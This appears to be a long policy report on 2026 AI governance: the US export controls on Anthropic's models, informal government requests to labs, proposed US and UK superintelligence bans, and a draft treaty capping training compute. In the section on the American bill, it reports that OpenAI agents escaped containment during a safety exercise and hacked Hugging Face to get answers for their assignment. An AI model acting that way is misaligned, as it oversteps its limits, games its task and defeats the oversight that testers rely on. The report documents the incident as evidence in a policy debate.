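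The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The company's older models stayed online.

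Even a company as large as Anthropic obeyed the order, which it called disproportionate. Investors had recently valued the company at more than $900 billion, and it had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the order.

### Why Anthropic?

Officials said they acted because Anthropic would not. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks alleged that Dario Amodei had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. The government was also worried about Chinese access to the model, Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns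 about Chinese access* reports.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only minor findings, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

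If other models could do the same things, why did the government restrict only Anthropic's? The company had been in a bitter dispute with the administration since February over how the military could use its models. Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation in August. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She described the government's evidence for those measures as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

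Lin's ruling concerned the February and March measures, so it doesn't show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite in June. The warning came from Amazon, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model. The earlier dispute probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but they also had a security concern, and the company improved its safeguards in response.

### The "is-informed" letter

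The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published rules. It can also privately inform a single company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain dealings. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. They often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

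Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

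The most contested step was treating access to a model as an export. When a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent to the customer. The department's export office, BIS, had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The November rule on rented chips avoids this problem by licensing the sale of the hardware, a much more conventional use of export law.

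The letter was new in other ways. The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but no earlier rule had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for users in Canada as well as China. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". The government would probably have had a stronger case if it had restricted access only from the countries it was worried about.

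On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

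One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

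The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted a judge to undo. No court appears to have decided whether the order was legal, so the government could try the same thing again. The next company to receive a letter would not know whether it had to obey, and few would want to risk criminal penalties to find out.

### How the controls ended

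Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, could use it too. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

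Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on standards for releasing its current and future models. It also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research.

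Fable came back more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The filter also caught some harmless work. At first, some routine coding requests went to an older model, Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

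The settlement left the government with most of its discretion. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. The exact terms of those promises remain secret. He set no criteria for bringing the requirement back and offered no hearing or appeal. Neither Congress nor the courts had to approve the controls or their removal, so the company's best way to get its models back was to satisfy the officials who had restricted them.

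### Requests to other companies

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This was the first sign that the order had changed how other developers behaved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the request held the model back for about 12 days.

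OpenAI said this should be a short-term step and had complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable, but it complied without a formal order. It may have done so partly because it agreed about the risks, but the government had also just shut down its main competitor's best products. The export controls lasted only 18 days, but the threat of new ones still adds weight to officials' requests.

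The agencies finished their voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models and who gets them first, without explicit authority from Congress. For example, it says, a president could approve one party's national committee for early access before an election and leave out the other's.

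This is a hypothetical example from a critic of the president, and the think tank accepts that the June order may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't check for favouritism under unpublished rules. The same author, Adam Conner, wrote in October that the public still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

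The framework exempts open-weight models, according to the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Officials may nonetheless consider open-weight models less urgent because they lag behind closed ones.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than it has disclosed, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so it is hard to judge how often this happens or how long the delays last.

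### The cryptography request

The government has reportedly made requests about research as well as releases. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

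The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. In the statement, they neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause.

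They had also restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to keep their models, including the ones they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended the research, arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations had reported the request independently, but both relied largely on unnamed sources, and the agency has reasons to play down its role. The government and the companies clearly communicated, since the companies say they consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, but it is much less clear whether anyone stopped working.

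That uncertainty matters for any attempt to restrict AI research. Millions of people could see that Fable had gone offline, but if a company quietly continued a forbidden line of research, probably only its employees would know. VandeHei had sources on both coasts and still could not establish whether all the companies had paused. Informal requests come with no inspectors or required records. They work if the company wants to cooperate or fears the consequences of refusing.

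### Using the same power against superintelligence

The June order is strong evidence that the American government can, and sometimes will, compel the country's most valuable AI companies to comply. Officials needed neither a new agency nor a political upheaval, and a president who had campaigned against regulating AI approved of the result. While the order was in force, it met the definition of a binding limit, because the threat of penalties made a leading developer give up something it badly wanted to keep.

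Lutnick restricted only who could use the finished models. Anthropic's American employees could still use Mythos 5 inside the company and train its successor. The ban on foreign staff came closest to slowing development, since AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, but it lasted only two weeks. A government could send every frontier developer a similar letter and keep foreign researchers away from new models for years. That would seriously hinder the companies, though they could continue with American staff.

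Export law is poorly suited to imposing broader limits on AI. It is meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so it gives the government little basis for telling an American company what it may build at home for American customers. The June shutdown was complete partly by accident, because Anthropic had no way to separate its American users from the rest. If developers start checking nationality, they could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans.

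A longer restriction would also give the companies more time and reason to challenge it in court. The Commerce Department could strengthen its legal position by publishing a general control on models above a stated level of ability. Mayer Brown notes that export law has a temporary category for new technologies that might suit such a control. Congress could also settle the question with a statute, but officials would still have to want to use the power against American progress in AI. When Lutnick lifted the controls in June, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

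## Bills in Washington and London to ban superintelligence

A statute could restrict what American companies build at home, which export law mostly cannot do. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. These bills go much further than the testing and licensing bills before Congress.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Their announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

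*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on less powerful "advanced" systems, defined as those trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

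The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Executives can't treat prison as a business expense, the way a large developer can treat California's $1 million fine.

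The condition for ending the pause would be easy to manipulate. A president could prolong the pause by leaving a few posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*).

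The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published by ControlAI, would punish individuals with up to life in prison. Companies would face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After a conviction, the court would have to order the model's weights, training data and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. The ban would also bind the British state.

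The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could designate suppliers of computing power, which would have to record who their customers were and what they used the computing power for. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without letting the company watch. Whistleblowers could get immunity from prosecution. The Home Secretary could also order any developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The inspection powers are much stronger than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention. But the offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, so a company could avoid them by moving its training runs and managers abroad.

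On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government said the bill was not the right approach and that it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

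The second reading, the first occasion for a full debate, was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs do not appear to have debated the bill that day. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first of its kind. This is weak evidence, because another Welsh news site had announced a debate led by Lake for 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). But the lack of a debate would fit how the Commons usually treats backbench bills. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows many bills reaching their second reading on a Friday and moving to a later date without a debate after an MP shouts "Object".

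### Would the American wording outlaw today's models?

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first has abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to have them. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

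Read literally, the first test would probably outlaw the leading models on sale in late 2026. Under the summary's wording, a system only has to match human performance, with no definition of which humans. The leading models already do a broad range of tasks at least as well as most people, including writing software, translating, summarising contracts and solving hard mathematics problems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios noted that the company's president had said it might qualify as AGI.

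A court's ruling could depend on which humans a model is compared with. Suppose a law banned any system that exceeded human performance on most intellectual tasks, and a court tested a model on 100 of them. If the model beat the average adult on 90, a typical professional on 60 and the world's best performer on 20, it would be illegal by the first two standards and legal by the third. The court would also have to decide what counts as one task, since a developer could list a hundred things its model does badly and a prosecutor could list a hundred it does well.

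The clause about modification covers even more systems, because it is easy to connect a chatbot to a web browser and let it work alone for hours, or to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Sanders and Casar can't have meant to ban every frontier model permanently, because their bill also sets up a process for approving advanced ones. American courts read a law as a whole and usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a judge might limit the ban to much stronger systems. But judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a developer might escape punishment even for building the kind of system the sponsors fear.

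The later text seems narrower. Stan describes the bill introduced on 23 September as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matched people would then no longer qualify, and "most" is stricter than "a broad range". The definition still doesn't specify which humans a court should compare the system with. If the sponsors mean the best humans, the law should say so.

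Other proposals add conditions. In LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of an earlier Senate bill, superintelligence must also be able to work on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself to get around human control. That bill uses the definition only to tell officials what to assess, so a borderline case would lead to an extra test rather than a prison sentence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also supported, requires a system that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Current models can arguably do the first and have occasionally done the second, but the third condition would exclude most of them.

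### What a prosecutor would have to prove

If the law defines superintelligence by what a system can do, prosecutors need a finished or nearly finished system to test. They would also probably have to show that the defendant knew about the forbidden abilities. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not convict a man of owning an unregistered machine gun without proving he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. AI developers are often surprised by what their models can do, so this knowledge would be hard to prove. Before the system existed, prosecutors could charge someone with attempting to build superintelligence, but they would then have to prove intent.

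The disempowerment test is even harder to apply. Inspectors can check whether a model hacks simulated networks or deceives its testers, but they can't safely let it try to overthrow a government. A jury would therefore have to rely on experts who disagree about what the test results mean.

ControlAI's draft has a similar problem. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition has the advantage of not comparing a model's intelligence with anyone's. But a very good hacking model might already be able to get around the police and do serious damage, and most people wouldn't call it superintelligence.

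Compute would be much easier to prove. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaches the American bill's threshold for a pause in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Prosecutors could use purchase records, electricity use and the cluster's logs to prove that a company did a large calculation, and could bring a case before training finished. However, the size of the calculation is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The sponsors sensibly use compute only for the temporary pause and base the permanent ban on the model's abilities.

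A law could also punish people for what they are trying to build. ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop" superintelligence, or to help others develop it. Some companies' intent would be easy to show today, since Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs and another developer is called Safe Superintelligence. Under such a law, they would presumably change these names and be more careful about what they write in emails. A law based only on goals would also punish a start-up with no chance of succeeding, but not a company that built superintelligence by accident.

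The draft also makes recklessness an offence, to cover accidents. The prosecution would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that the defendant ignored a risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have taken. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved an AI system's ability to independently hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies such as weapons. Companies would also have to take precautions against improving these abilities. A separate offence covers automated AI research, in which an AI system chooses goals or methods that no person has approved in advance.

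These rules would be the easiest for prosecutors to use because they would not have to prove that anyone was close to superintelligence. But the rules ban far more than superintelligence. A London security company that trained a model to break into networks, to help customers fix weaknesses, would be improving one of the four abilities. It could not defend itself by showing that the work was meant to be useful. In practice the draft would cap those abilities at roughly their current level, and general progress in coding would probably exceed the cap.

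It also contains mistakes that Parliament would have to fix. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

### Can a law ban something that doesn't exist?

Critics argue that it is unclear what a ban would prohibit. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises the argument that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge rather than a single product, so the United States could no more outlaw it than outlaw mathematics. A speaker in the House of Lords said in January that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

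But legislatures have banned things before anyone made them. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Nobody had cloned a person, but the law named one physical act that a doctor could recognise and avoid. Building superintelligence involves no such distinct act, because developers would reach it, if at all, through the same training that produces ordinary products. The critics are right that this makes the law hard to write, but that is a reason to ban identifiable steps, such as very large training runs or unsupervised AI research, rather than to conclude that no ban can work.

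In *The AI Ban We Need*, the campaigner Miotti cites the hole in the ozone layer as a precedent. The hole stopped growing after countries acted together, which shows governments can respond to a global danger before the worst happens. But they were restricting specific chemicals, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for them.

The sponsors also cite past pledges by AI companies to halt (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Several of the companies' employees have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

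### If AI is an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a deeper objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. That would give people time to notice problems and keep control. If this is right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power in those companies and leave fewer people able to study the technology or defend against its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever view is correct.

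Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, says that a ban would sacrifice faster medical research, higher productivity and lower prices (ITIF, 2026).

These objections apply mostly to the American bill's pause. If AI stays ordinary, a narrowly written ban on superintelligence would do very little harm, because nobody would build the system it forbids. The pause would stop useful products immediately, and the charters that followed would favour companies with enough lawyers to obtain them.

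Events in 2026 have weakened part of the argument for treating AI as a normal technology. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for businesses to adopt them, and AI that speeds up AI research would need only a few laboratories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that being able to prove theorems does not give a model the power to run a country. The disagreement is largely about whether very capable software can get that power before people notice and stop it.

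Supporters of a ban can also argue that a legislature could repeal an unnecessary ban but could not undo a superintelligence that had taken control. This is the strongest reason to act early, though reversing a ban would also be difficult, as the American nuclear industry's loss of experienced builders showed.

### The chances of passage

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti gives the American one "long odds" in a Congress that has failed to agree on much milder rules. Like the other AI bills, it will need to be reintroduced in January and could then face a veto from President Trump. It would probably also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. If Trump remains opposed, the earliest realistic chance is probably 2029, after the next presidential election. An earlier Sanders bill to halt construction of new data centres has seen no action since it was referred to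 a committee in March, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Opponents will also say that a ban would let China take the lead. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Sanders's bill would make an international ban American policy. But on 1 and 2 September, just before Sanders announced the bill, all the G20's members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI (Forkast).

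In Britain, backbench bills very rarely become law without the government's help. Sobel wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is a substantial number, but Parliament has well over a thousand members, and a member can support binding rules without supporting this bill. The government's position is unsettled. In July a minister told the Lords that it was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling in October to agree how far AI rules should go.

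But a British government that changed its mind could act quickly. Parliament passed the cloning ban less than a month after a court ruling exposed a gap in the existing law. It could move as fast after a serious AI accident, and ControlAI's draft would be ready to use.

### Repealing a ban

The American bill calls its prohibition permanent, but one Congress can't prevent the next from repealing an ordinary law. Repeal would take a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The Senate's 60-vote rule, which makes a ban difficult to pass now, would also make it difficult to repeal. A constitutional ban would be harder still to repeal, but the one on alcohol lasted less than 14 years.

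A president hostile to the law could undermine it without a repeal. Prosecutors could stop bringing cases, and the department could decide that no system counted as superintelligent. Congress could refuse to fund the department, but then the department could not issue charters, and companies that obeyed the law could not build advanced AI at all.

In Britain, a government with a majority in the Commons could repeal the law even if the Lords objected, since the Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. The Home Secretary could also weaken ControlAI's version without repealing it, because the draft says the Home Secretary "may" designate suppliers of computing power but does not require it. Only designated suppliers have to keep a register of their customers, so if the Home Secretary designated none, the ban would stay in force but the government would lose its best way to learn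 who was breaking it.

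## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: how it would be checked and enforced

A company could escape a national ban by moving its training runs abroad, and a rival government could ignore the ban altogether. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty meant to prevent both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium and noted that few people had tried to draft one.

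The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Treaty inspectors would therefore only have to prove how a developer used its chips, while prosecutors under the American and British bills might have to prove what the developer knew or intended.

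### Two countries in charge

Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the treaty. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

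Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge because no halt could last without both. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not restrain other countries, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign the treaty, because China claims it as its own territory. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

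### The cap on training

Under the draft treaty, anyone could do a training run of up to 10²² operations without telling the authorities. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

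The treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ on further training of models that existed before it. Between 50 and 100 of these models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many of them have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them.

The treaty's cap on training compute is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the cap. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not train replacements with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it.

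Governments would enforce the cap mainly through chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic but optimistic. The largest unmonitored cluster would then reach the first limit in

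10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

The cap is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take two years. The draft's figures for other clusters show how much depends on their size:

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
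| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

Someone could try to cheat by splitting a training run across several small clusters. Six clusters of 16 chips could together reach the cap in about four months, if they could train one model efficiently over ordinary internet connections. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way and researching how to do it.

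### Finding and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find and declare its larger clusters. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

Large data centres are easy to find. One H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines are visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Police would have to find clusters of that size through sales records, informers and sting operations.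 Official sales records would not include smuggled chips, of which China alone may have hundreds of thousands.

New chips should be easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to its data centre, and production would stop anywhere they could not. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile and then leaves the treaty.

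Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs an operator had declared to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one. Slowing them is less reliable against reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

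Military and intelligence sites could have lighter checks, with less access for foreign inspectors. This might persuade more governments to sign, but a government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at these sites.

### A cap that weakens every year

Like any compute threshold, the cap would weaken as methods improved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability comes from extra compute, and credited the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year:

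compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ 6ᵗ

A hundredfold reduction therefore takes ln 100 ÷ ln 6 = 2.6 years. By then, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²², and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. A legal run just under the cap would match a run of nearly 10²⁶ operations today, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. To keep the same protection against small clusters, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to one within about 18 months.

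The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Results for the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Scher and colleagues use threefold, which is closer to most other estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several near that figure, including a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. At threefold, a hundredfold reduction takes just over four years, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. The price of chips for the same number of operations also falls about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

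Small clusters may gain less than these averages suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations in language models one at a time. A well-known estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than a hundredfold at small scales. Most of the remainder came from methods that help much more with large amounts of compute. This is encouraging for the treaty, since a secret team with 16 chips might not benefit from everything the big laboratories had learned. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than the models a treaty would target, so the finding may not hold at larger scales.

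A limit on results would avoid the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit would remain just as strict if training became cheaper. As a treaty rule, though, it would require inspectors to examine models as well as count chips, and it would not cover abilities added by reinforcement learning.

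### Banning research

Supporters of the treaty can reply that methods improve because people work on them, so banning that work would slow the improvement. The draft forbids research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

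If the ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5 times, a hundredfold reduction would take more than eleven years. The cap on training should also slow these gains, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the past improvement came from growing compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

Averages also don't show sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own. A small group might find a comparable improvement, and governments would get little warning.

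Some people would not restrict research. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, under which researchers could safely publish better methods because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. This would work only if dangerous models need large clusters, which Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models put in doubt.

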